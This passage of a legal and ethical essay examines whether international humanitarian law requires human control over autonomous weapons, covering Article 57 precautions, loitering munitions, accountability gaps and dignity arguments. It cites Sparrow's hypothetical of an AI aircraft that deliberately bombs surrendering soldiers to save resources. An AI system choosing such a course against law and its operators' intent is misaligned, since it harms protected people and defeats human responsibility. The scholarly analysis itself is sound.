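If an attack begins only when a munition picks out a target, nobody has decided on that particular attack, and it is hard to see who has complied with Article 57. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack starts. It holds that each strike is a separate attack, and that all of them begin when a person activates the weapon. It points out that under Amended Protocol II, the treaty on mines, several rules that usually govern attacks apply once a soldier lays the mine.

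This answer supports the American position in one way. If the person who activates the weapon has decided on every attack that follows, the human decision Article 57 requires has already been made, and nobody needs to approve the strikes later. The ICRC itself writes that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and to carry out the attack.

But it also makes her task harder, because she must judge strikes without knowing their time, place or target. The ICRC says she must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with the law, over the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for every change she could reasonably foresee. The attack lasts as long as the search, so the duties that apply during an attack last that long too.

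The word "ensure" in the ICRC's test arguably demands more than the treaty does. Article 57 requires what is feasible, which the ICRC defines as practicable or practically possible, and proportionality depends on the harm an attacker should expect. No artillery officer can guarantee where every shell will land. If a commander foresees a one-in-a-thousand chance that her munition will misidentify a civilian lorry as a missile launcher, the American test is whether launching it is still consistent with due care, whereas the ICRC's test, read literally, seems to forbid the launch.

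The ICRC has a similar worry about swarms and weapons that keep learning, because their users can predict the effects only as probabilities. The same is true of shells, but gunners know roughly how shells scatter. The stronger objection is that the probabilities may be unknown for a machine that has changed since its last test. The ICRC describes using a weapon in that state as "tantamount to blind firing".

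### Six hours over a search area

At six in the morning, a commander launches a loitering munition to search 400 square kilometres for enemy air-defence radars. She wants to protect a bombing raid that will begin at eight. The munition can stay airborne until noon, carries one warhead, and dives on the first signal that matches one on its list.

She can assess several things at launch. Radars that guide anti-aircraft missiles are military objectives by nature, like tanks and warships, so they are unlikely to become civilian objects by noon. She knows the size of the warhead and how often the sensor confused different radars in trials. She can find out whether a nearby airport uses a similar frequency. She knows from recent photographs what stands next to the sites her side knows about. She can also compare the munition with alternatives, such as a drone whose operator sees the target before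 firing.

Other assessments go out of date. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. When strikes on radars are part of a larger attack on the enemy's air defences, the ICRC lets a commander judge the advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack, so at half past seven she can count a large advantage. By ten the bombers are home, and destroying a radar may gain her much less. Her own troops may have captured it, or, if it is mobile, it may have been moved next to a village clinic.

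An invented rate shows how quickly a commander's assessment can become outdated. Suppose that an irreversible change that would make a strike unlawful occurs at each radar site on average once every ten hours. The chance that the commander's assessment of a site still holds after *t* hours is then e^(−*t*/10), which is about 90% after one hour and 55% after six. If the area contains five independent sites, the chance that all five assessments still hold after six hours is e^(−3), or about 5%. Because the munition will hit only one site, someone applying a due-care standard would use the 55% figure, while someone who has to vouch for every possible strike would use the 5%. Both figures are far too low, but a half-hour search over a single site gives 95%.

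| Assessment | What she knows at launch | What can make it lapse | What can restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the target military? | This type of radar is military by nature | Capture, a ceasefire | A narrow target list and a short search |
| How much civilian harm is likely? | What stands near the known sites | The radar moves, or people arrive | A small area without civilians |
| What is the military advantage? | It protects the raid at eight | The raid ends, or her superiors cancel it | A search that ends with the raid |
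| Can she call it off? | Whether the radio link works | Jamming | A protected link, or a timer |

If the commander confines the search to a valley her scouts have just photographed, and to the half-hour around the raid, nearly everything she concluded at launch will still be true when the munition strikes. That meets the standard in the 2019 report, where the ICRC wrote that combatants must make their assessments reasonably close in time to the attack, and that any assessments they build into a plan must stay valid until someone carries out the plan. The Pentagon would probably accept the attack too. According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons in use today attack only objects of this kind, in places without civilians, and almost all have a human supervisor, with mines the main exception.

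Limits on time and area are much less effective for other targets. A lorry that an army has borrowed to carry troops to the front is a military objective only while it does so. An hour later it may be civilian again, and families may be fleeing in lorries of the same make. No target profile based on shape or heat can distinguish a lorry carrying troops from one carrying civilians.

It is harder still to judge whether a person is a lawful target, because a person's status can change within seconds. A soldier laying down his rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. States also disagree about what a white flag means. The ICRC reports that Belgium and France treat it as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. Motive can matter too. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to help the enemy is a lawful target while he does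 it, but not if he steals for his own gain. The ICRC therefore finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban such uses and to limit the targets of other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. In August, its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) criticized the draft then before states for doing neither. The paper also said the new rules should strengthen the law "beyond existing IHL" where necessary, so the ICRC is evidently not claiming that every limit it wants is already binding.

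### Weighing civilian deaths in advance

A commander could try to make the proportionality judgement before launch and have the machine apply it. She might decide that destroying a radar before a raid justifies endangering two bystanders but no more, and program the munition to hold off if its sensor counts three or more people within 50 metres. In one sense the evaluation is hers, because she decided what the radar was worth and the machine only counts people.

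However, her figure is right only for the advantage she expected. After the raid, even two deaths may be excessive, but the munition's limit will still be two. She can add a rule for that case, and another for when the people near the radar are children, but each rule covers only a case somebody foresaw. Limits on time and area help because they reduce the number of cases she has to foresee.

It would be different if the software estimated both the harm and the advantage and compared them itself, because no person would then have weighed this strike. The ICRC says that even the definitions of a combatant and a military objective call for value judgements that are hard to reduce entirely to a formula. This seems more clearly true of proportionality.

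People make the judgement without a formula, so the lack of one does not prove that only people can make it. But with no agreed way to check such judgements, a trial could show at most that the machine's fall within the range of those that experienced commanders reach. That might satisfy someone who thinks the law requires a reasonable result, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks the law requires a person to have weighed the lives. The wording of Article 57, "refrain from deciding to launch", gives some support to the second view, though it places the decision at launch.

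### Who has to call off an attack

The Protocol uses different wording for the next duty. Under Article 57(2)(b), "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The sentence does not specify who must cancel or suspend the attack, or to whom the problem must become apparent.

On a literal reading, a munition that detects a bus beside the radar it is attacking and aborts has fulfilled the duty to cancel an attack. Francis Grimal and Michael Pollard go further in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, considering a future machine that could refuse an order that appeared manifestly unlawful. Such a machine might comply with the duty to cancel better than a frightened crew would.

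The ICRC interprets the duty to take precautions as one that continues to bind people during an attack. It concludes that neither instructions issued beforehand nor a technical feature such as self-deactivation is enough on its own to fulfil that duty.

The duty to stop an attack when a problem becomes apparent cannot lapse just because nobody is watching; otherwise a commander could escape it by looking away. The ICRC rightly says that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse her from precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. If a drone with an operator could have destroyed the same radar, and the operator could have stopped the attack when the bus arrived, the law may require her to use that drone. Between two autonomous weapons, it may require her to use the one she can recall.

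This is probably the best argument that current law sometimes makes human control compulsory, and it does not assume that there are things machines can never do. But it requires control only where control is available and would make civilians safer. If jamming makes a radio link useless, or if the autonomous munition would spare more people than the drone, the same reasoning may favour the munition. The ICRC does not treat a live link as indispensable either. It says that a weapon its user cannot deactivate must have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, with a back-up.

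Tim McFarland (2022) argues in *Minimum Levels of Human Intervention in Autonomous Attacks* that, at a minimum, the people responsible for an attack must keep the practical ability to meet their legal obligations. They need enough information about the attack and how the weapon interacts with its targets and surroundings, and enough ability to affect the weapon as changing circumstances require. In the half-hour search of an empty valley, very little will change, so a timer might be enough. Over a town, the commander may need live video and a working link.

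McFarland's standard has the advantage of not prescribing one form of control, such as an abort button. But a commander cannot easily tell how much information is enough, and McFarland acknowledges that quantifying the required capacity is the harder problem.

### The duty to use discretion in each case

On all of these arguments, a weapon is acceptable if the commander's judgement at launch remains sound until the weapon strikes. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti (2016) disagree. In *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, they argue that autonomous weapons are unlawful because they fix decisions in advance, even if the outcomes are good. Lieblich (2016) presented the argument to states at a CCW meeting in Geneva, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*.

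He offered it as a way out of a stalemate. People who judge weapons by results can always answer an objection by imagining a better machine. People who object on principle have to say that more deaths without the machine are preferable to fewer with it. They also have not explained why peacetime ideas such as due process should apply in war.

Lieblich argued that war has become a form of government. Lawyers once saw war as a struggle between whole peoples, in which individuals had no separate claims. In his view, most modern wars are fought between a powerful state and an armed group, in a territory without an effective government. He argued that the attacker owes civilians there some of what a government owes the people it rules, because it decides their fate and nobody else can protect them.

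Administrative law governs how officials may use power over individuals. In many countries, an official who has discretion over a decision, such as whether to grant a licence, must consider each case and may not commit to a fixed answer in advance. Lieblich finds a similar idea in Article 57(1), which requires armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians. He reads this as a duty to keep exercising discretion throughout an operation, until somebody pulls the trigger. An autonomous weapon has no discretion to exercise at that moment, because its program has already determined what it will do.

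He gives two reasons for the duty. First, the state should show respect by considering the particular person whose life it is about to take. Second, nobody can foresee everything in a situation as complex as war, so officials who never adjust will make bad decisions in the long run, even if they are right in some cases.

Lieblich also anticipated several replies:

- Schmitt and Thurnher had located the discretion in the programmers and in the commander who deploys the weapon. He answers that the programmers exercised theirs too early, which is exactly his complaint.
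- The commander faces a dilemma. If she can foresee exactly what the weapon will do, it is too simple to meet the law's complex standards, and if she cannot, she has not really decided.
- An engineer might program the weapon to freeze in complicated situations, but recognising that a situation is complicated takes discretion too.
- A bullet also cannot change its mind, but it arrives almost at once, so there is rarely anything new to consider. A weapon that searches for hours is different.

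The dilemma is less convincing than it looks, because a simple, predictable weapon may be good enough for attacking radars in an empty valley, where the law's standards are not hard to meet. Lieblich replies that such empty battlefields are now uncommon, but even if they are, that does not make an attack on one unlawful. He adds that even enemy soldiers may be owed some discretion, because the moral case for killing them rests partly on the threat they pose. He concedes that this challenges the traditional view of the law, under which soldiers may be targeted because of their status.

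A bigger difficulty is that armies have always relied on orders given in advance. A sentry may have instructions to fire on any vehicle that drives through a barrier. Such an order is meant largely to spare him from having to judge the merits again himself, and a soldier generally has to disobey only when an order is manifestly unlawful. If military lawyers have cleared the instruction, a sentry who follows it seems to use no more discretion than a machine would.

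Defenders of the duty can answer that the sentry sees the driver and can hold his fire if she is an old woman who has obviously misread the sign. Article 57 requires an attack to stop once such a mistake is apparent. This seems right, but it narrows the duty, because armies may then decide most cases by rule as long as somebody can still notice an exception.

The rule is much the same in English administrative law. Lieblich cites *British Oxygen v. Minister of Technology*, a 1970 House of Lords case. The judges let the ministry keep its rule against paying grants on items that cost less than £25, because an authority may have a firm policy as long as it is willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. By that standard, a munition with fixed instructions would be acceptable if it had an attentive supervisor. One that nobody could reach for six hours would have to detect exceptions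 itself.

The duty's basis in the law of armed conflict is also uncertain. Michael Schmitt, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, calls it "an open question" whether the constant-care article restates customary law, and says its precise meaning in concrete situations is unclear. If the article is not custom, it does not bind the United States. Even for parties to the Protocol, it is hard to derive a whole doctrine of administrative law from the words "constant care", especially since the rest of Article 57 spells out what attackers have to do. The constant-care requirement also protects civilians and not enemy soldiers.

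The picture of war as government suits a state that bombs an armed group in another country whose government has collapsed. It fits Russia's war with Ukraine much less well, since each side has a functioning government and Ukraine does not govern the Russian soldiers it shoots at. Both armies in that war have also quickly developed more autonomous drones.

### If a machine could make the evaluation

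Kevin Jon Heller thinks critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and feels no fear or anger. Real soldiers are not like that, and Heller (2023) expects that machines will eventually comply with the law better than human soldiers do. If he is right, some arguments in this dispute hold up much better than others.

*Programmed to Obey*, by the Israeli scholars Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky (2025), makes an argument that Heller's prediction would not directly answer. The law permits attacks on legitimate targets but never obliges anyone to make them. A commander who finds a beaten enemy column on a road may destroy it or let it go. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that autonomous weapons would always use all the force the law allows against every legitimate target. A weapon could then obey every rule and still make war much worse than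 the people who wrote the rules intended.

That danger is real, but part of it comes from how people use the weapon. The commander can also show restraint at launch by choosing a shorter target list than the law allows, but from a distance she cannot relent at the last moment. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that much better protection for civilians might outweigh their argument, and that a machine able to imitate human restraint would weaken it. They also think that human rights law supports a requirement of human control better than the law of armed conflict does.

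| Argument | View it supports | Would a capable machine defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines cannot judge proportionality or recognise surrender | Necessary-condition view | Yes |
| Article 57 places duties on people | Necessary-condition view | No, but a person may be able to meet them at launch |
| Somebody must be able to call off the attack | Necessary-condition view | Yes on the literal reading, no on the ICRC's |
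| Each case needs fresh discretion | Close to a free-standing rule | Yes, if the machine can reconsider its own instructions |
| People should stay free to hold their fire | Free-standing rule | Partly, if it can imitate restraint |

The duty of discretion is close to a free-standing rule because an army would break it by fixing its decisions in advance, even if every strike hit a lawful target and harmed no civilian. But the duty does not strictly require human control, because Lieblich limits his claim to machines that lack "human-like metacognition", the ability to think about one's own thinking and so to notice that an instruction no longer fits. A machine with this ability could exercise discretion itself. If the duty requires only that the system notice and respond to exceptions, engineers could test for that without settling whether it thinks as people do.

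The ICRC's argument holds up better, since even a capable machine is not one of "those who plan or decide". But using such a machine would clearly meet only one of the ICRC's two main demands. The first is that the commander ensure that every possible strike will be lawful. With a munition that reliably avoids unlawful strikes, she could do that at launch, even for six hours over a town, by satisfying herself that it works. The second is that a person determine that the attack is lawful. If judging the machine reliable is enough, the ICRC and the Pentagon would have little to disagree about in such a case. If she must instead have weighed the particular people near the particular radar, the law already forbids the munition, however good it is. The wording of Article 57 fits either reading.

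## Human control as a condition for holding people responsible

Many supporters of human control care more about who answers for an attack afterwards than about who weighs the lives beforehand. Stop Killer Robots told the GGE in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that "meaningful responsibility and accountability" are possible only with meaningful human control over weapons. It is unfair to punish people for what they could not control, so if nobody controlled a weapon when it killed unlawfully, a court cannot fairly punish anyone for the killing. Human Rights Watch (2015) argued that someone should be punishable because punishment deters others, shows victims that a court has condemned the guilty person, and makes people less likely to blame a whole nation.

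The need to hold people responsible gives human control a purpose other than accuracy. Suppose a machine hits the wrong building once in 10,000 attacks and the best human crews do so once in 1,000. A family whose daughter died in the machine's one mistaken attack may still want someone held responsible, even if the army can prove that the machine spared nine other families. But control is still a means here, because this argument would give no reason to insist on it if some other arrangement ensured that someone was held responsible.

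### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known version of this argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). He holds that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be responsible for the deaths in it, and that we owe our enemies at least this much. He imagines an aircraft with advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources.

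It would be unfair to blame the programmers if they warned the buyer that the machine could attack the wrong targets. If the machine learns from experience, they are no more responsible for its choices than parents are for the choices of their grown children. It is fairer to blame the commanding officer while the weapon is merely unpredictable. Sparrow compares that case to artillery, where whoever orders the shot accepts the risk that a shell will stray. But the more the machine really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer. No one can punish the machine either, unless it can suffer in a way that other people would take seriously. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

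*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) rejects as incoherent the idea of a machine that makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers is a fairly good answer, since children make real decisions without being fully responsible for them. However, an adult who sends a child into battle has committed a wrong that a court can punish, whatever the child does next. States could likewise make it an offence to deploy such a machine.

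Others think the commander can be held responsible for what the machine does. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that she chose to activate the weapon and could foresee that it might make errors. That is a reason to blame her if the risk was unreasonable, but if it was reasonable, it is hard to see what she did wrong. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance. A defence minister who did so could hardly call it unfair if she had to resign. But her promise would not be the proof of guilt that a criminal court needs to imprison her.

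### A strike on a clinic

Suppose a lieutenant launches a munition that searches the edge of a town for rocket launchers, on a mission her colonel has approved. In trials, the munition mistook something else for a launcher in one attack out of 500. This time it dives on a lorry delivering oxygen cylinders to a clinic, and nine patients die. Nobody meant to attack a clinic or ignored a warning.

The lieutenant helped to cause the deaths, but Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that legal responsibility also requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC), is stricter. It requires both intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary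 course of events". The lieutenant meant to launch the munition, but knowing that there was a one-in-500 chance of error is far from being aware that it would hit the clinic.

The colonel's position is less clear if he approves 1,000 such attacks. He should expect two wrong strikes, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.998^1,000, or about 86%. A prosecutor might argue that he knew wrong strikes would occur in the ordinary course of events, but a general who orders 1,000 artillery missions knows much the same thing. A court that convicted the colonel on statistics alone would have to convict the general too.

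The duty to keep troops under responsible command is organisational, but Article 28 also makes a failure of command a basis for criminal liability. A court can convict a commander of crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures in his power. Crootof (2016) explains in *War Torts* why this rule fits autonomous weapons badly. The commander's liability depends on a crime by a subordinate, but the lieutenant lacked intent and a munition cannot commit a crime. The commander also cannot punish the munition and may be unable to stop it.

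Even if judges treated the munition as a subordinate, the colonel had no particular reason to expect this strike. The "should have known" standard is broader than the rule at the earlier tribunal for Yugoslavia, which required information alarming enough to justify an inquiry. But *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a system acting at machine speed may give its commander no warning before the harm occurs. It is also unclear whether one munition's mistake counts as a warning about the others, though it probably should if they run the same software.

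The ICC can try only natural persons, so it cannot try the company that made the munition. Under article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person is liable for assisting a crime only if they did so "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and an engineer who designed the munition to find rocket launchers had no such purpose. Liability is less clear for a supplier who learns that an army is using their system to commit crimes and keeps providing updates. The ICRC's *Contemporary accomplices?* (2026) discusses the possible liability of companies and people who supply AI targeting systems.

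The state's responsibility does not depend on any of these people being guilty. Article 25 expressly preserves it, and under the general law of state responsibility the acts of a state's armed forces are acts of the state. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* notes that it therefore does not matter who or what carried out the attack. If the army could feasibly have checked a map that showed the clinic, the state broke the duty to take precautions and owes reparation. But if the army did everything feasible and the mistake was reasonable, there may have been no breach, in which case the state owes nothing.

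### Recklessness and ordinary accidents

A few changes to the facts would give prosecutors someone to charge:

| Change to the facts | Who might be criminally liable |
|---|---|
| The lieutenant sees the clinic on live video and lets the attack continue | The lieutenant |
| The colonel learns that she plans to attack the clinic and does nothing | Both of them |
| An engineer secretly programs the munition to attack clinics | The engineer |
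| The colonel sends a munition that cannot tell lorries from launchers into a crowded town | The colonel, if recklessness is enough |

The last case is uncertain because it depends on whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Crootof treats it as enough, as the Yugoslavia tribunal did. Article 30 of the Rome Statute looks stricter, and a thesis by Kolomeitz (2023) refers to the "banishment of recklessness" from the Statute. The colonel might therefore be guilty before some national courts but not at the ICC. States could close this part of the gap by making reckless deployment a crime, without requiring human control over each attack.

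Human-operated weapons leave the same gap when nobody is reckless. A pilot who bombed the clinic because she honestly mistook the lorry for a launcher would also have lacked intent. A later article with the same title, *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022), describes a gap built into the law of armed conflict, under which nobody is liable for lawful but unintended harm, however many civilians die. Such cases existed before autonomous weapons, though autonomy may make them more common and harder to explain.

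Crootof had already noticed in 2016 that the campaigners' argument has a problem, because identifying the person in control of a weapon does not make that person guilty. A well-trained operator with enough information may carefully decide to use a well-tested weapon, and the weapon may still do something terrible. Everyone would know who had been in control, but a court could not convict an operator who lacked a guilty state of mind.

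A recent strike shows how easily a weapon's autonomy can distract from an ordinary question of guilt. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), Ukrainian investigators and other experts examined the wreckage, and the drone's onboard AI reportedly chose the object to attack. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes that operators had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks, but that it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering people, and he asks who intended those deaths.

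Perhaps nobody did, but the operators apparently intended to blow up fuel tanks at a petrol station, and unless the station was a military objective, that was already an attack on a civilian object. A prosecutor would need to know what the operators thought the station was for, as would be the case if they had steered the drone by hand.

### Criminal responsibility when AI only assists

When AI recommends targets and people approve them, a person is in control in the usual sense, but guilt can still be hard to prove. An officer who approved a target in Gaza after a brief review may honestly have believed the AI's recommendation was correct. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) uses the war in Gaza to argue that judges should adapt command responsibility and accessory liability to such systems, in preference to strict liability, which requires no proof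 of fault.

Crootof had objected that similar proposals turn negligence into a war crime. Soldiers kill people by accident at checkpoints and in traffic, and if carelessness were enough for guilt, she argues, every commander would be a war criminal. Prosecutors would then either bring no cases or choose them for political reasons. Her objection is strong against punishing a single careless mistake, but weaker against punishing a commander who sets a target quota that leaves no time for checking and keeps it after reports of errors.

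The ICC might eventually have to consider such a case. Opinio Juris' *Netanyahu and Gallant ICC Arrest Warrants* (2024) suggests that the warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister could let the court examine attacks involving AI, subject to many "ifs". The warrants concern their alleged responsibility, as civilian superiors, for attacks intentionally directed at civilians. Article 28 sets a stricter test for civilian superiors than for military commanders. Civilian superiors must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them, so a prosecutor would need evidence of what the system's users reported up the chain of command.

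*Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) argues that errors in war will usually come from a series of linked human and machine failures, so accountability should cover the whole system. This approach seems right for finding out what went wrong, but it is less helpful to a criminal court, which has to decide what each defendant knew.

Logs could help with both. A munition can record its software version, the image it matched and the last instruction it received, while a frightened gunner may remember little. Responsible Statecraft proposes compulsory disclosure of algorithms after strikes and independent investigations modelled on those in aviation. Such records would also make it harder for a commander to pass off a deliberate killing as a malfunction. But the records may not survive. Castellanos-Jankiewicz warns that when jamming cuts the link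 to a drone behind enemy lines, nobody can verify what it detected, even after the strike. Hehir (2026) reports in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that the Pentagon said it could not determine whether it had used AI in reported strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024.

### Making the state pay

In 2016, Crootof proposed reserving criminal law for people who act intentionally or recklessly, and holding states liable for "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong, such as a careless injury, for which the victim can claim compensation. She defined war torts as serious violations of the law of armed conflict that make a state responsible, and wanted states to be strictly liable for those caused by their autonomous weapons. Victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless, which may be impossible when thousands of people have worked on the software. In her 2022 article,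 she proposes that states also pay for lawful harm to civilians.

Strict liability also affects how often a state uses a weapon. A state that pays only for carelessness pays nothing if its army is careful, however often it uses the weapon. Under strict liability, if the state pays $5 million for every wrong strike and one use in 500 goes wrong, each use has an expected cost of $10,000. That might persuade an army to choose another weapon near a town. But a rich army might accept the added expense, which is why Crootof reserves criminal law for conduct that states want to stop altogether.

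The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 shows what such a system could and could not achieve. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, but it never admitted fault, and the Navy never publicly punished anyone. Crootof writes that the Aegis system mislabelled the airliner as a fighter, but Kahn and colleagues give a contrary account. In both accounts a human crew decided to fire, and nobody was convicted. Crootof thinks states may be more willing to pay if the law does not call them criminals.

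Enforcement is the main weakness. The International Court of Justice can hear disputes between states only with their consent, and in 2016 none of the United States, Russia, China and France accepted its general jurisdiction. Crootof suggests a special tribunal, with independent officials who could sue on behalf of victims. A state that expects to be sued has little reason to join, but she argues that after a sufficiently terrible accident the public will demand punishment, and that states may then prefer compensation to a hurried expansion of criminal law.

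### The operator who takes the blame

A badly designed rule of human control could make responsibility less fair. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Crootof cites Elish's work in discussing Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The stall alarm was silent during the worst of the stall and sounded whenever the pilot took the right steps to recover, so those steps seemed to make things worse.

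An officer with 20 seconds to approve a target could be in a similar position. If the machine labels a clinic as a command post and the officer has no other source of information, the public can blame him for approving the strike even though he had no real chance to prevent it. Sparrow also raised this problem when he asked whether a pilot is still responsible if she fires based on an AI system's information about the target.

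Criminal law gives this officer some protection, because if he made an honest mistake, he lacked the intent that article 30 requires. Military discipline gives him less, since an army may dismiss or demote him for carelessness alone. His superiors, who chose the system and the 20 seconds, may escape both criminal and disciplinary penalties. The main worry is therefore that armies and the press will make scapegoats of operators, rather than that innocent operators will go to prison.

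The need to assign responsibility also helps to define "meaningful" control. An operator can be fairly blamed for a mistake only if they had enough information to notice it, enough time to consider it and a real power to refuse. Where no operator could meet those conditions, as with a gun that must hit a rocket within seconds, it would be fairer to assign responsibility to the officers who tested the gun and decided where to use it.

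### Whether liability could replace control

States could combine these ideas by paying compensation for every wrongful strike without requiring proof of fault, naming an officer to certify where each weapon may be used, punishing reckless certification, and giving investigators the logs. Victims would get compensation and an explanation, and officials would have good reasons to be careful. In the clinic case, these measures would achieve more than requiring the lieutenant to approve the strike, because her approval would not have made her guilty or entitled anyone to compensation.

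Human control would add something if a person could notice what the machine misses. If the lieutenant has live video and sees a red cross on the clinic's roof, she can stop the attack or be held responsible for letting it continue. But the duty to take precautions already gives her army a reason to provide the video, if feasible. If she would notice nothing that the machine misses, having her watch doesn't increase her guilt or make the patients safer.

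Nobody has built the full set of liability rules, and the states most likely to use these weapons have little wish to pay compensation for their mistakes. Until those rules exist, requiring a person to control each attack may be a useful second best, especially against commanders who would like to blame a machine for a deliberate crime. This fits the instrumental view if the "other rules" that control helps to carry out include those on punishment and reparation. Ney's list of distinction, proportionality and precautions should have included them.

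The weapon in the test question obeys every rule at least as well as people do, so it should cause no more unlawful deaths than they would. Like them, it may still kill civilians in lawful accidents. Concern for responsibility is therefore a good reason to make the state compensate victims' families, but a poor reason to forbid the weapon. Anyone who would still forbid it must believe that a machine wrongs the people it kills, regardless of who compensates the families or goes to prison.

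## Human dignity and the public conscience

*Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (Heyns, 2017) separated two questions that people often treat as one: whether machines can choose targets properly, and whether they should have the power of life and death even if they can. Heyns, a South African lawyer who had investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, answered no to the second. He accepted that machines may one day target better than people in many situations, and that more people would then die if machines were kept out of the decision.

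### How a machine might wrong the people it kills

His best-known complaint is that the weapon reduces a person to data. As he understands it, dignity entitles each of us to be treated as a separate and irreplaceable individual. An autonomous weapon registers only a pattern that matches its program, and would kill anyone else who produced that pattern, so it treats its victim as an object to destroy. Human Rights Watch also objects that such weapons reduce people to "data points", and adds that a machine cannot respect the value of a life because it is not alive itself.

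Another objection is that autonomous weapons kill without anyone first weighing the life they take. Asaro (2012) develops this objection most fully in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*. He argues that no program could replace a judge, however good its verdicts, because people are entitled to put their case to human reason. He thinks killing in war is similar, because distinction and proportionality oblige a combatant to consider the lives at stake as well as sort people into the right categories. An officer may pass that duty to a subordinate, whom she must then supervise, but not to a machine, because only a responsible person can take it on.

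So even if the machine is measurably better, it should only advise a person, who must make an informed decision each time. Asaro adds that a poorly trained operator who confirms a stream of targets may be no better than an automaton.

Heyns agrees that killing without deliberation is arbitrary, but he requires deliberation only somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, not before every shot. He could even imagine control being meaningful where people only wrote the program and kept a real power to override it.

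Heyns also argues that using autonomous weapons rules out mercy. In December 1943 Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot, came upon a crippled American bomber and escorted it to safety, although shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross. An autonomous weapon in his place would presumably have fired. Heyns concedes that few people under attack get a real chance to appeal to the enemy's humanity, but he thinks it matters that they can still hope for one.

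The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), which grew out of a meeting of experts, puts more weight on intention. A soldier who fires at a vehicle intends that particular attack, while someone who activates an autonomous weapon intends only attacks of a certain kind. Afterwards she can explain that the victim died because he fitted the target description, but she may have no reason to give for killing him in those circumstances. The ICRC holds that giving reasons is part of taking moral responsibility, so the weapon weakens that responsibility. It says this concern would remain even if the weapon were highly predictable and reliable in attacking combatants.

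That last step makes this an argument for human control as an end. The conclusion is milder than Asaro's, however. The ICRC asks for a "sufficiently direct and close connection" between what the user intends and what the weapon does, and admits that people disagree about how close that connection must be.

### Artillery fire and mines

Suppose a battery fires forty shells at night into a wood where enemy infantry are asleep. The law allows this, and hardly anyone thinks it degrades them in some special way. An argument from dignity therefore has to explain what an autonomous weapon would do to the infantry that the shells do not.

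| Complaint | Shells fired into the wood | Anti-personnel mine | Autonomous weapon searching the wood |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim is only data | Yes, a grid reference | Yes, a weight on a plate | Yes, a sensor pattern |
| Nobody weighs this person's life | An officer weighs the attack, but no individual life | Nobody does | An officer weighs the launch, but no individual life |
| Mercy is impossible | Yes, once the shells are in the air | Yes | Yes, unless a supervisor can intervene |
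| The user does not intend this particular attack | She does, at a known place and time | She does not | She does not |

The complaint about data applies as much to the shells as to the weapon. If anything, the sensor registers more about the victim than the gunners know. Both the gunners and the officer who launches the weapon understand that they are killing human beings, so that understanding does not distinguish the two cases either.

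The argument from mercy is only slightly stronger. The gunners' officer and the officer with the autonomous weapon can both decide to leave the wood alone, but once either attacks, neither weapon has any capacity for mercy. Stigler could show mercy because he flew close enough to see the damage, but fighting at a distance had made that rare long before anyone thought of autonomous weapons.

Asaro's argument depends on what counts as a case. If someone has to consider each person who may die, the argument also rules out the shelling. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) points out that nobody demands that soldiers reflect on the gravity of every shot. If considering each attack is enough, the shelling meets the requirement, but an officer who sends an autonomous weapon over the same wood for ten minutes seems to have considered her attack too.

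The ICRC's version of the argument is the strongest, because the gunners' officer knows where and when her shells will land. But the two officers' knowledge differs in degree, since the gunners' officer knows less if the shelling goes on all night, and the other officer knows more if her weapon searches one small wood for ten minutes. The argument supports limits on area and duration, which the ICRC also wants for legal reasons, much more than it supports a rule that a person must approve each strike.

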